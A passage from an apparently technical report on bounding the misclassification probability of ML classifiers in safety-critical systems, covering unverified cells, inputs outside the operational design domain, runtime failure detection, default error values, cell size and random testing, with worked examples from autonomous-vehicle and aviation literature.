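Even a method designed to be conservative can miss this kind of problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied methods that search for the prior belief least favourable to the system. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. When the analysis distinguished the two failure types, restoring 95% confidence took about 10 trillion further successes,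 roughly a thousand times as many as when it lumped them together. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further successes could restore that confidence.

The lumped analysis gave the worst case under its own model, but a more detailed model gave a worse result. Salako and Muhammad found a similar effect when they allowed each outcome to depend on the one before. As failure-free decisions accumulated, the worst-case confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero, because a long run of successes can just mean that conditions have stayed easy. A cell-based assessor faces the same risk when calculating *a* if they treat, for example, day and night images in a cell as interchangeable.

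A bound on pmi holds only for the profile used to calculate it. Bishop and Povyakalo recalculate their example after moving probability from class 5 to class 3, which raises class 3 from 0.002 to 0.102. With the original six tests in class 3, the bound rises from 0.0010 to 0.040, or to 0.051 by the single-bin formula. If class 3 had no tests, the bound would rise from 0.0030 to 0.103, because every extra input in that class counts as a failure.

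A few extra tests for rare classes make the bound less sensitive to such shifts. An assessor who is unsure of the profile can also use the highest plausible mass for each untested class. *More Agents, More Reliable?* gives a formula for this based on usage logs. If a class appears m times in M logged demands, its highest expected mass is

(m + s) / (M + s)

where s is a number the assessor chooses to set the weight of prior uncertainty. With s = 2 and 10,000 logged demands, a class that has never appeared could still have an expected mass of 0.0002. The formula assumes that future demands will resemble the logged ones, so it gives no protection if the system starts to receive inputs from outside its ODD.

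## Inputs outside the operational design domain

An ODD lists real-world conditions, such as public roads in Germany, daylight and no snow. The cells of a reliability model are regions of pixel values or of a latent space, which don't correspond to countries or times of day. An input can therefore be outside the ODD but in a well-tested cell, or inside the ODD but in an untested one.

### The ODD and the tested cells

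Every possible image falls in some cell, so the partition itself has no outside. The boundary that matters is the edge of the tested cells. For a stop-sign recogniser designed for German roads, the four combinations might be:

| | In a tested cell | In an untested cell |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A German stop sign in clear daylight, much like those in the test data | A German stop sign half covered by a sticker, unlike anything in the data |
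| Outside the ODD | A French stop sign that looks just like a German one | A Chinese stop sign |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also uses a Chinese traffic sign as an example of an input outside the ODD of a European car. The paper contrasts it with a rare European sign that is inside the ODD but appears in only a few training images and is outside the region the model has learned. In a further case, the training data are adequate but the model has failed to learn a particular sign. If the assessor has tested the cells for that sign, those cells have a high measured error rate and need no default value.

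The French stop sign is the easiest case to overlook because nothing in the image shows that the car has left the ODD. A data error can also hide the fact that an input is outside the ODD. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the ODD, into 2,000 feet, which looks like an ordinary take-off. They call such data "inliers" and suggest cross-checking against a different kind of sensor.

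For the same reason, counting the held-out inputs that fall in unlisted cells cannot measure how often a system leaves its ODD. A photograph from France, for example, may fall in a listed cell and count as covered. The assessor has to check the conditions directly, using records of location, light or weather, but these records contain no information about the sticker.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues that no finite training set can cover every feasible picture of a runway, and proposes instead defining "out-of-distribution" by how well trained models perform on an input. This definition could suit a monitor meant to catch inputs that the model will get wrong. It would undermine a reliability claim, though, because classing every badly handled input as out-of-distribution guarantees a low error rate on the rest. For a reliability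 claim, the assessor should fix the ODD before seeing the test results.

### Two ways to account for exits

Let p be the probability that the next input is outside the ODD. Then

pmi = (1 − p) × (error rate inside) + p × (error rate outside)

The assessor can either report this whole sum, with the error rate outside the domain set to 1, or report only the error rate inside the domain and address exits from it elsewhere in the safety argument.

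*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the only safe failure probability to assume for inputs outside the ODD is 1, because there are infinitely many such inputs and nobody can test a representative sample of them. This gives the worst-case formula from the previous section, with p as the unverified mass.

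Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses the conditional form. The quantity that has to meet the target is

(probability that the assumptions hold and the output is acceptable) / (probability that the assumptions hold)

Dividing by the probability that the assumptions hold leaves exits from the operational design domain out of the reliability estimate. Burton says a separate argument must show that the assumptions are valid and remain valid in operation.

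Some papers make the surrounding system responsible for handling inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD). Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines failure probability over the inputs in the ODD and requires the system's architecture to keep all other inputs from reaching the model. Kaakai and colleagues apply a similar rule at each level of an aircraft system. If an input is outside the model's ODD but inside that of the component around it, the component has to filter it out or route it to another function. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of a pedestrian detector approved only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

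An error rate that is conditional on inputs being inside the ODD can leave out how often the system is used outside it. If the error rate inside the ODD is 0.001, the claim is 0.001 whether none of the inputs or half of them fall outside. If 5% fall outside, the overall error rate is about 0.051 in the worst case, where all of those inputs cause errors.

Narrowing the ODD also improves a conditional figure. Suppose 90% of a classifier's inputs arrive by day, with an error rate of 0.001, and 10% at night, with an error rate of 0.02. The overall rate is 0.0029. Restricting the ODD to daylight lowers the claimed rate to 0.001, but the classifier will make just as many mistakes unless something stops people from using it at night. Under the unconditional rule, the same change raises the bound to about 0.10, because the assessor replaces the measured night-time rate of 0.02 with 1.

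Sometimes the ODD itself is wrong. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off component with an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. If the designers meant to include cargo aircraft, a conditional claim would leave out many normal take-offs, while an unconditional claim would count them all as failures. The high failure total would at least prompt someone to look for the cause.

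The unconditional total also has a limitation, because it combines classifier errors with exits from the operational design domain. A total of 0.002 could consist of 0.0015 from classifier errors and 0.0005 from exits, or the reverse. A better classifier would help most in the first case, while better control over where people use the system would help most in the second.

The total also doesn't show whether exits occur one at a time or in long runs. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. It must not miss a sign in more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has a 10% chance of a miss, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is about 0.00005.

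Now suppose that fog puts one image in 1,000 outside the ODD and the classifier misses the sign in every foggy image. If the foggy images were scattered at random, the vote would absorb them, and the probability of failure would barely change. But fog usually lasts for a whole taxi operation. One operation in 1,000 would then fail outright, which is five times the target. (Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent even in normal conditions, and uses the independent model only to set requirements, not to verify them.)

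Exits can also disable several safeguards at once. Suppose a component has a total failure probability of 0.002, including 0.0005 from exits, and a second channel misses 1% of signs. If the two fail independently, both will fail with probability 0.00002. If the second channel also fails whenever the system is outside the ODD, the figure is

0.0015 × 0.01 + 0.0005 = 0.000515

or about 26 times as high. Reporting the error rate inside and the exit probability separately, alongside the total, lets a system engineer make this correction.

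### The stop-sign recogniser

Kläs and colleagues illustrate their method with a component that decides whether a camera image contains a stop sign. Its ODD, which they call the target application scope, is public streets in Germany. The component fails when it misses a stop sign without warning that it might be wrong. They require 99.99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.002. False alarms do not count as failures, so this probability is a narrower measure than pmi, and the test set needs only images that contain stop signs.

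With testing alone, the upper confidence bound from testing, a, must be at most 0.002 if the car never leaves the ODD. With 100,000 test images, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149 signs. That is a rate of about 0.0015, which is below 0.002 to allow for sampling error.

**Adding exits.** Cars cross into France, and Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues assume a probability of 0.0005 that an input is outside the ODD and count all such inputs as failures. The requirement becomes

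a ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

Exits from the operational design domain use up a quarter of the permitted risk, so by the same statistical calculation, the recogniser may now miss only about 106 signs in the test.

**Detecting failures at runtime.** Some methods flag answers that are likely to be wrong, so that the car can slow down, switch to another algorithm or ask the driver to take over. In the example, such a method flags 85 of 200 failures. The observed share is 43%, but the lower confidence bound, d, is only about 0.30. Kläs and colleagues use the formula

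risk ≤ a(1 − p − d) + p

which raises the permitted value of a to 0.0015 / 0.6995, or about 0.0021.

The exact formula is a product. An unflagged failure inside the ODD requires the input to be inside (probability 1 − p), the recogniser to miss the sign (a), and the monitor to miss the failure (1 − d). Adding the exits gives

risk ≤ a(1 − p)(1 − d) + p = a(1 − p − d + pd) + p

The published formula leaves out the term a × p × d because it subtracts the flagged failures as if every input were inside the ODD. It therefore understates the risk, but only by 0.0021 × 0.0005 × 0.30, or about 0.0000003, which is roughly one six-thousandth of the target.

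**Detecting exits with GPS.** Suppose that half of the out-of-scope inputs arise because the car is outside Germany, and that GPS detects this 99% of the time. The share of exits detected, g, is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The formula becomes

risk ≤ a(1 − p − d) + p(1 − g)

and the permitted value of a rises to about 0.0025. Even a perfect GPS receiver would leave the other half of the exits, with a probability of 0.00025, undetected.

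Finally, Kläs and colleagues suppose that 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and that each wrong label hides a real failure, so the assessor has to subtract 0.001 from every limit. The table shows the results. The paper gives the number of permitted misses only for the first row, and the rest follow from the same calculation.

| What the argument includes | Permitted a | Permitted misses in 100,000 images | Permitted a with 0.1% wrong labels |
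|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | About 149 | 0.0010 |
| Exits | 0.0015 | About 106 | 0.0005 |
| Exits and failure detection | 0.0021 | About 161 | 0.0011 |
| Exits, failure detection and GPS | 0.0025 | About 192 | 0.0015 |

Wrong labels have a larger adverse effect than exits in this example. If both are included and there is no runtime detection, the recogniser could miss only about 25 signs in the test.

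The figures for failure detection are slightly inconsistent. A recogniser that missed 200 signs in 100,000 images would have an upper bound of about 0.0026, which is above every limit in the table. A better recogniser would produce fewer failures for testing the monitor. If the monitor caught 43 of 100 failures, the lower bound on d would fall from 0.30 to about 0.26. An assessor could avoid this by collecting failures from a larger set of images.

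The result also relies on four figures (a, d, p and g), so its guaranteed confidence is 99.96% rather than 99.99%. The larger doubt is whether anyone can justify 99.99% confidence in an expert's estimate of p.

### Estimating the probability of an exit

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating p from fleet data on where cars have been, from recorded images, and from how often traffic signs have changed. They do not expect statistics alone to be enough, and recommend adding expert estimates that are pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. The figure of 0.0005 is an assumption for the example.

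To show by statistics alone that p is below 0.0005 with 99.99% confidence, the assessor would need about 18,400 independent inputs, all inside the ODD. Images from the same journey are not independent, so this could mean thousands of journeys. Even then, the result would describe only past use, which cannot include a sign that Germany has yet to introduce.

Breaking p down by cause helps show which parts rest on data. An assessor might attribute 0.00025 to driving abroad, 0.00015 to new sign designs and 0.0001 to everything else. Location records could support the first figure and the history of sign changes the second, while the third would be a judgement. Adding the figures is safe even if the causes overlap, because counting an input twice when it is outside the domain for two reasons overestimates p.

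The target in the example concerns images with stop signs, so the assessor must also measure p as the share of those images that are outside the ODD, not the share of driving time spent outside it. If a car spends 0.05% of its time abroad but encounters stop signs twice as often there, p is about 0.1%.

Kläs and colleagues treat p as a function of time that can only increase, because signs, buildings and vehicles gradually change, so a reliability claim eventually expires. Suppose testing gives a bound of 0.0010 and the target is 0.002. Without runtime detection, p can then rise to about 0.0010 before the claim fails. If p starts at 0.0005 and grows by 0.0002 a year, the claim is valid for two and a half years. An assessor could extend it by collecting new test data and widening the ODD to include the new signs.

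In a cell model, an operational profile fitted only to data from inside the ODD assigns those inputs a total probability of 1. If an input falls outside the ODD with probability p, the assessor should multiply every cell's probability by 1 − p before adding a term for outside inputs. Otherwise the probabilities add up to more than 1.

### When a detector earns numerical credit

Many researchers have trained models to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors but do not count them in the reliability estimate. Developers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on a representative sample of inputs from inside the ODD, but they have no such sample from outside it to measure how often the detector misses an input there. Tests on selected datasets can show that one detector is better than another,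 but the miss rate in use may be very different.

GPS gets credit because it measures one of the ODD's conditions directly. Engineers can test a receiver on both sides of the border and use fleet data to find what share of ODD exits involve crossing it. The light sensor in the pedestrian example has the same advantage.

The difference can be put in a formula. Let c be the share of real exits that belong to kinds on which someone has properly tested the detector, and let b be an upper bound on its miss rate for those kinds. If it misses all other exits, then

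miss rate ≤ c × b + (1 − c)

For GPS, c is 0.5 and b is 0.01, so the miss rate is at most 0.505. This matches the credit of 0.495 in the example. An assessor could credit a learned detector in the same way if they could defend a value for c. With b = 0.01 and c = 0.9, its miss rate would be at most 0.109. But if nobody knows what share of future exits will resemble the test cases, c could be zero, which makes the bound 1.

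Better detectors do not remove this problem. A useful detector must accept some inputs, and all the exits from the operational design domain that occur in practice could be among them. Without some assumption about what exits look like, a useful detector has no guaranteed miss rate below 1.

Some images from outside the operational design domain (ODD) cannot be identified as such from their content alone. Suppose 30% of outside images look exactly like images from inside the ODD, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of those inside images. It must then accept 99% of the identical outside images, so it misses at least 29.7% of all outside images.

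An assessor can still bound a detector's miss rate for exits that another record identifies. For instance, the assessor could use GPS logs to find images taken abroad and run an image-based detector on them. If the detector flagged all of 300 independent images, its miss rate for that kind of exit would be below 1% with 95% confidence. With an exit probability of 0.0005, a random sample of operational data would need about 600,000 inputs to contain 300 exits. The bound would apply only to kinds of exit that the fleet had already encountered, and GPS would have detected most of the exits in this example without the image-based detector.

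Hodge and colleagues treat detectors as central to establishing when a system has left its ODD, but caution that this is not simple in complex environments. They list causes that a detector might pick up, including blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and heavier fog than the designers expected. Engineers can create test cases for some of these, for example by blurring images to a known degree, which would give a value of b for blur. The assessor would still need field data to show how much blur contributes to c.

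Rare exits also make false alarms a practical problem. With an exit probability of 0.0005 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that caught every exit would still raise about 20 false alarms for each real exit. Raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more exits.

Detecting an exit does not make the system safe by itself. Kläs and colleagues set a target for the component alone, whose job is done once it has given a warning. For the whole system, the assessor needs the probability f that the response to the warning fails, perhaps because the driver takes over too late. The contribution from exits is then

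p × [(1 − g) + g × f]

With p = 0.0005, g = 0.495 and f = 0.1, this is 0.00028, compared with 0.00025 if the response always works. Undetected exits add much more to the risk than failed responses do. If GPS detected 99% of exits, failed responses would account for most of the remaining risk.

### Aviation and automotive standards

Aviation guidance mostly follows the conditional approach. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". EASA is still developing its rules. It published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned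 a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

The domain is difficult to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA's guidance depends on definitions of the operational domain and the ODD but gives developers no further help in writing them. The paper proposes a method for doing so. An assessor needs precise definitions to estimate p. If an ODD specifies only "good visibility", two people with the same flight records could disagree about how often the aircraft left it.

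The main industry standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart, are writing it jointly as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that same month, still listed the standard as under development.

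Kaakai and colleagues call their treatment of the ODD one of the cornerstones of this document. If the final text follows it, developers will have to specify that a model receives no inputs from outside its ODD and assign those inputs to another part of the aircraft. They will also have to study the outside inputs that occur in service to check whether the ODD should have included them. These requirements would not supply a value for p, so someone would still have to show how often the filter lets an outside input through.

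For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is inadequate. Burton explains that it requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, and validation targets to show that the system meets the criterion. Burton's conditional formula can express such a criterion. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include a driver switching on a daylight-only system at dusk. A manufacturer that reports only a daylight error rate would therefore need a separate argument about drivers who use the system after dark.

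Two other documents address AI and autonomy more directly. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 (first published in 2020) covers the safety evaluation of autonomous products. UL 4600 sets no numerical pass mark, so a developer who follows it still has to choose between a conditional and an unconditional claim and justify the choice in the safety case.

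## How far the default value moves the final estimate

Every unverified region needs a default value, an error rate that the assessor assigns by rule because nobody has measured one. In the worked allocation, the options range from 0.004, the average of the tested cells, to 1. How much this choice changes pmi depends on how much operational mass is unverified and how well the classifier performs elsewhere.

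### The sensitivity formula

Let u be the unverified mass, a the average error rate in the verified cells, and d the default value. Then

pmi = (1 − u) × a + u × d

The estimate increases linearly with the default value d, with a slope of u, the fraction of inputs that are unverified. If 3% of inputs are unverified, raising the default by 0.1 raises the estimate by 0.003, regardless of how well the classifier performs on the other inputs. When d = 1, the estimate is given by the worst-case formula and cannot fall below u.

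Setting pmi equal to a target t gives the largest unverified mass that the target allows when d is greater than a:

u ≤ (t − a) / (d − a)

If the target failure rate is 0.001 and the measured rate is 0.0005, a default of 1 limits u, the share of inputs assigned the default, to about 0.0005, or one input in 2,000. If the assessor can justify a default of 0.1, the limit rises to about 0.005, or one in 200.

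The default also determines how precisely the assessor needs to know u, because an error in u changes the estimate by that error times (d − a). The Good–Turing estimate of the empty mass had a typical error of 0.002. An error of that size has no effect if d = a, but moves pmi by about 0.002 if d = 1, which is half of what the verified cells contribute.

A similar difference explains why the mix of reading questions mattered so much for GPT-4o in the earlier example. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* found that changing the mix hardly moved the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did about equally well on both kinds of question.

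Economists use the same formula for missing data. Manski (2026) shows in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that, without assumptions about the missing outcomes, a proportion's possible values span a range as wide as the probability that an outcome is missing. A larger sample does not narrow this range. In the worked allocation, pmi could be anywhere from 0.0039 to 0.0339.

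Using the average rate amounts to assuming that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is also doubtful for empty cells, because their inputs tend to be rarer than those in tested cells.

The statistician William Cochran helped develop a worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954 but later judged its values too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers should accept a wide range when the data support nothing narrower, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. There are also many intermediate assumptions between assuming nothing and assuming that data are missing at random. An assessor can use a different default for each class of unverified input, depending on the evidence.

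### Six rules for the worked allocation

The allocation has 0.020 of its mass in empty cells, 0.007 in skipped cells, 0.002 in cross-boundary cells and 0.001 outside the ODD. The fourth row of the table uses the earlier example in which the classifier got 3% of singletons wrong.

| Default values | pmi | Share of pmi from defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in any unverified class | 0.0039 | 0% |
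| Average rate for every class | 0.0040 | 3% |
| Average rate for empty and skipped cells, failure for the rest | 0.0070 | 44% |
| Singleton rate for empty cells, average rate for skipped cells, failure for the rest | 0.0075 | 48% |
| Average rate for skipped cells, failure for the rest | 0.0269 | 86% |
| Failure for every class | 0.0339 | 89% |

Using the average rate as the default gives almost the same result as ignoring the unverified inputs. The default for empty cells matters most, because they hold two thirds of the unverified mass. Changing their default from the average to failure adds 0.0199 to pmi, while the same change for skipped cells adds 0.0070.

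When every unverified input counts as a failure, improving the classifier barely helps. Halving its error rate in the verified cells would lower pmi from 0.0339 to 0.0319, a 6% reduction.

The assessor can also work backwards from a target. Suppose pmi must be at most 0.01, and cross-boundary cells and inputs outside the ODD count as failures. That leaves about 0.0031 for the empty and skipped cells, which hold 0.027 of the mass, so the classifier meets the target if it misclassifies no more than about 12% of the inputs in those cells. It made six mistakes on 200 singletons, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on their error rate. This evidence would support the target if singletons are representative of both kinds of cell.

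### Published estimates with 1% of inputs failing

Zhao and colleagues give a single pmi estimate for each dataset. The table shows three of them recalculated, assuming the evaluated cells held 99% of the operational mass (the paper's example of a stopping threshold) and the classifier got everything else wrong. The last column assumes 95% instead.

| Dataset | Published pmi | If 1% of inputs also fail | Increase | If 5% also fail |
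|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0049 | 0.0148 | 3.0 times | 0.055 |
| MNIST | 0.0365 | 0.0462 | 1.3 times | 0.085 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.234 | 0.242 | 1.03 times | 0.273 |

The recalculated figures are hypothetical and do not appear in the paper. Zhao and colleagues tested every cell in the running example, and they do not report how much mass the tested image cells held.

The 1% default adds 0.008 to 0.010 to each estimate, which triples the lowest and barely changes the highest. The default therefore matters most for the best classifiers. If the classifier in the running example made a tenth as many mistakes in the verified cells, its recalculated estimate would fall by less than a third, from 0.0148 to 0.0105. The same improvement would lower the CIFAR10 estimate from 0.242 to 0.033.

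The default can also move the estimate by much more than the reported statistical uncertainty. The published 97.5% upper bound for the running example is only 0.000008 above the estimate. Counting 1% of inputs as failures raises the estimate by more than 1,200 times that amount.

Other choices can move the estimate even more. Dong and colleagues chose and weighted the tested neighbourhoods differently and estimated a pmi of 0.000474, 77 times lower than the earlier estimate, for an MNIST classifier with the same training and test errors as the one in the table. If 1% of inputs failed in both cases, the two estimates would be 0.0105 and 0.0462, so a large default would hide most of the disagreement between the methods.

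### Cell size

The estimate depends on how the assessor draws the cells, although the true pmi does not. A smaller cell is more likely to have one correct label throughout, but also more likely to be empty.

Suppose 50,000 data points are spread evenly at random over the unit square, inputs in use follow the same distribution, and a straight vertical boundary separates two classes with no gap between them. With k cells along each side, the share of cells that are empty is about

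e^(−50,000 / k²)

The boundary runs through one column of cells, which holds 1/k of the mass. The table shows how much mass the assessor would count as failure if they treated both the empty cells and the boundary cells as failing.

| Grid | Mass in empty cells | Mass in empty or boundary cells |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | Below 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 85 × 85 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 150 × 150 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
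| 250 × 250 | 0.449 | 0.452 |
| 500 × 500 | 0.819 | 0.819 |

The total is lowest with a grid of about 85 × 85, whose cells are nearly three times as wide as those in the running example. With ten times as much data, about 0.004 of the mass would still count as failure on the best grid.

Zhao and colleagues keep cells smaller than the shortest distance between differently labelled points. If the classes have no real gap between them, this rule can leave more of the space empty as the data grow. With n points spread as above, the expected number of pairs with different labels within a distance r is n²r³, so the closest such pair is typically about n^(−2/3) apart. A thousand points would need cells 0.01 wide, or 10,000 cells, about 90% of them empty. A million points would need 100 million cells, about 99% of them empty.

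If there is a real gap, the shortest distance stops shrinking once it reaches the width of the gap, and new data then fill the cells. An assessor who redraws the partition because the estimated distance has changed should also recalculate the unverified mass. In the dense synthetic dataset, the distance was about half that in the other two datasets, which led to four times as many cells. The shorter distance could be due to a narrower gap or more data.

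Fine divisions also reduce the share of inputs covered when the assessor needs a statistical guarantee for each part. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that act only when a prediction seems trustworthy. One was a language model that chose which software function to call, with a target of at least 80% correct calls in every group of requests. With all requests in one group, the guarantee covered 79% of them. With two groups it covered 67%, and with four, 41%.

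Coverage can rise before it falls as the number of groups increases. For a recommendation system, going from one group to two raised coverage from 65% to 79%, because each group could have its own threshold for acting. With 18 groups, coverage fell to 47%. In another test, Priye and colleagues stopped groups from merging across categories with different meanings, which reduced coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points. The one-label rule similarly prevents an assessor from merging cells across a class boundary.

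An assessor who tries several cell sizes should not just report the size that gives the lowest pmi. When Priye and colleagues used the same data to construct groupings and choose between them, they overestimated the coverage of the chosen grouping by 0.34 on average. Choosing with separate data reduced the overestimate to 0.05.

An assessor can make better use of several partitions by combining their results. If each gives a valid range for pmi, the true value lies in all of them. For example, ranges of 0.002 to 0.015 and 0.004 to 0.040 together narrow the estimate to 0.004 to 0.015. Manski combines ranges for patient survival this way, assuming that patients of different clinicians have the same chance of survival. Combining partitions of the same input space requires no such assumption, because they all describe the same pmi. If the ranges come from confidence bounds, the assessor still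 has to correct for using several at once.

### When the default changes which model looks better

If two classifiers have the same unverified mass and the same default, the default adds an equal amount to both estimates and cannot change their ranking. But the unverified mass can differ even when both classifiers are evaluated on the same data. A formal verifier may verify more cells for one network than for the other, or a slower network may leave more cells untested when time runs out.

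Suppose classifier A has a measured error rate of 0.002 and an unverified mass of 0.03, while classifier B has a measured rate of 0.004 and an unverified mass of 0.01. Then

pmi of A = 0.00194 + 0.03d

pmi of B = 0.00396 + 0.01d

The lines cross at d ≈ 0.10. If each classifier gets its own average rate, A looks twice as good, at 0.002 against 0.004. If all unverified inputs count as failures, B looks more than twice as good, at 0.014 against 0.032. The second comparison suits a regulator deciding which classifier has enough evidence behind it. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes, because A's higher figure may only reflect less testing.

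*More Agents, More Reliable?* contains a published example of such a reversal. It combines the three language models that read hazard statements, using a program that keeps each statement reported by at least two of them. If the voting program itself fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability w, the paper puts the system's failure probability at

v + (1 − v) × w

This has the same form as the worst-case formula, and v acts as a floor. The main results use a v of 0.001, which gives the system a failure probability between 0.036 and 0.062, compared with 0.082 to 0.126 for the second-best model on its own. With v at 0.05, the system's range is 0.083 to 0.108, so most of its advantage disappears. With v at 0.10, the system is worse than that single model, because its whole range, 0.131 to 0.155, is above the model's.

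How the paper counted its evidence had an even larger effect. The tests covered only nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model. Counting each substance, rather than each submission, as one observation raised the upper end of the system's range from 0.062 to 0.407. The ranges for the system and the best single model then overlapped, so the tests could no longer show which was better.

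### Published tests of the default

Herd and colleagues varied the default directly for a program that detects people in road images. Their estimate of the detection rate in each situation is

belief + base rate × uncertainty

For n observations, belief is the number of successful detections divided by n + 2, and uncertainty is 2/(n + 2). The base rate is the success rate assumed in the absence of evidence, so it serves as the default value. The final estimate is again a linear function of the default, with the uncertainty as its slope.

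Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the estimated detection rate only from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, which had 4,242 observations. In fog at dawn or dusk, with 22 observations, the estimate rose from 0.217 to 0.283. With no observations, the uncertainty is 1, so the estimate would equal the base rate and rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

The foggy images contained only 22 of the 24,650 people in the data, so the change there would move the overall detection rate by about 0.00006. This small effect does not show that the overall result is insensitive to the base rate, because the weights come from observed frequencies, which leave out any situation nobody has recorded. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that describing driving conditions in more detail would create many situations with little data, where the estimate would come mostly from the assumed base rate.

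Dong and colleagues plotted pmi against the number of neighbourhoods tested, and the estimates for their ground vehicle settled as that number grew. This shows that the sampling error was shrinking, but it does not test the default value, because every neighbourhood surrounds an existing data point.

### What to report

Salako and Muhammad make sensitivity analysis the final step of a reliability assessment. If the result barely changes over a range of assumed values, the assessor does not need to settle on one of them. If it changes a lot, readers need to see the range. For a cell-based estimate, the report should include:

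- the operational mass in each class, how the assessor estimated it, and an upper confidence bound
- the default value for each class and the reason for it
- pmi at the lowest and highest defaults that someone could reasonably defend
- the share of pmi that comes from defaults

For the worked allocation, an assessor who relied on the singletons would report a pmi of 0.0075, 48% of which comes from defaults. The assessor would also report that pmi is 0.0070 if empty cells have the same error rate as tested ones, and 0.0339 if every unverified input fails. A reader who rejects the singleton evidence can then use 0.0339 without redoing the analysis.

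The assessor should choose the defaults before seeing whether the total meets the target. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whatever values produce a pass, a practice that Manski calls "conflating science and advocacy".

It also helps to separate the sources of uncertainty, so a cell-based report could give one range for sampling error, one for uncertainty about the operational profile and one for the defaults. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, the range for the voting system was 0.026 wide when the mix of substances was fixed, and 0.038 wide when the share of substances with a single hazard statement could vary from 5% to 35%. The paper concluded that the evidence about the models limited the result more than the evidence about their use.

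Dong and colleagues use fault trees, diagrams that combine the failure probabilities of components into a failure probability for the whole system. An engineer can run the fault tree twice, once with pmi at its lowest default and once at its highest, and see whether the system meets its safety target in both cases.

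## Reducing unverified probability with tests, field data and fallbacks

The worst-case rule counts every input in an unverified cell as a mistake, however well the classifier does elsewhere. The main objection is that an assessor can test the classifier on labelled inputs drawn at random from the operational profile, without sorting them into cells. These inputs will fall in unverified cells about as often as inputs do in use, so the result covers those cells too.

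### Random tests reach every cell

The rule of three applies to mistakes as well as to unlisted cells. If a classifier makes no mistakes on N independent random inputs, its pmi is below about 3/N with 95% confidence and about 4.6/N with 99% confidence. With 3,000 tests and no mistakes, the 95% bound on pmi is 0.001, including any contribution from empty cells. Bishop and Povyakalo report that engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the Sizewell B protection software to support a pfd of 0.001, and that 5,000 successes give a 99% bound of 0.0009.

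The method also works when the classifier makes some mistakes. If it got 50 of 10,000 random inputs wrong, the 95% bound on pmi would be about 0.0063. Counting every unverified input as a failure gave 0.0339 for the worked allocation.

This is consistent with the earlier five-class example, where leaving class 3 untested gave a bound of 0.0030 despite 2,994 successes in the other classes. There, the assessor fixed the number of tests in each class in advance and gave class 3 none, so a system that always failed on class 3 was certain to pass. With 3,000 random tests, a system that failed on all of class 3, which has a mass of 0.002, would pass only 0.25% of the time.

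The gap between the two bounds widens as the cells get smaller. Suppose the unit square has 62,500 equally likely cells and a classifier passes 3,000 random tests. At least 59,500 cells received no test, so a calculation that treats the counts as fixed gives a bound above 0.95, while one that uses the random draw gives 0.001. The fixed-count bound is higher because it allows for a classifier that fails in exactly the untested cells. The random-draw bound assumes that the classifier existed before the draw, so its failures could match the untested cells only by luck.

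Training data cannot serve as the random sample for the same reason. Training adjusts the classifier after the draw so that it gets those inputs right. A program that memorised 60,000 training images and got everything else wrong would pass 60,000 tests, and the formula would put its pmi below 0.00005. Developers who pick the model with the best test score, or fix a mistake and rerun the same tests, weaken the bound in a similar way. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers in nuclear protection who find a failure have to correct the software and restart testing from scratch.

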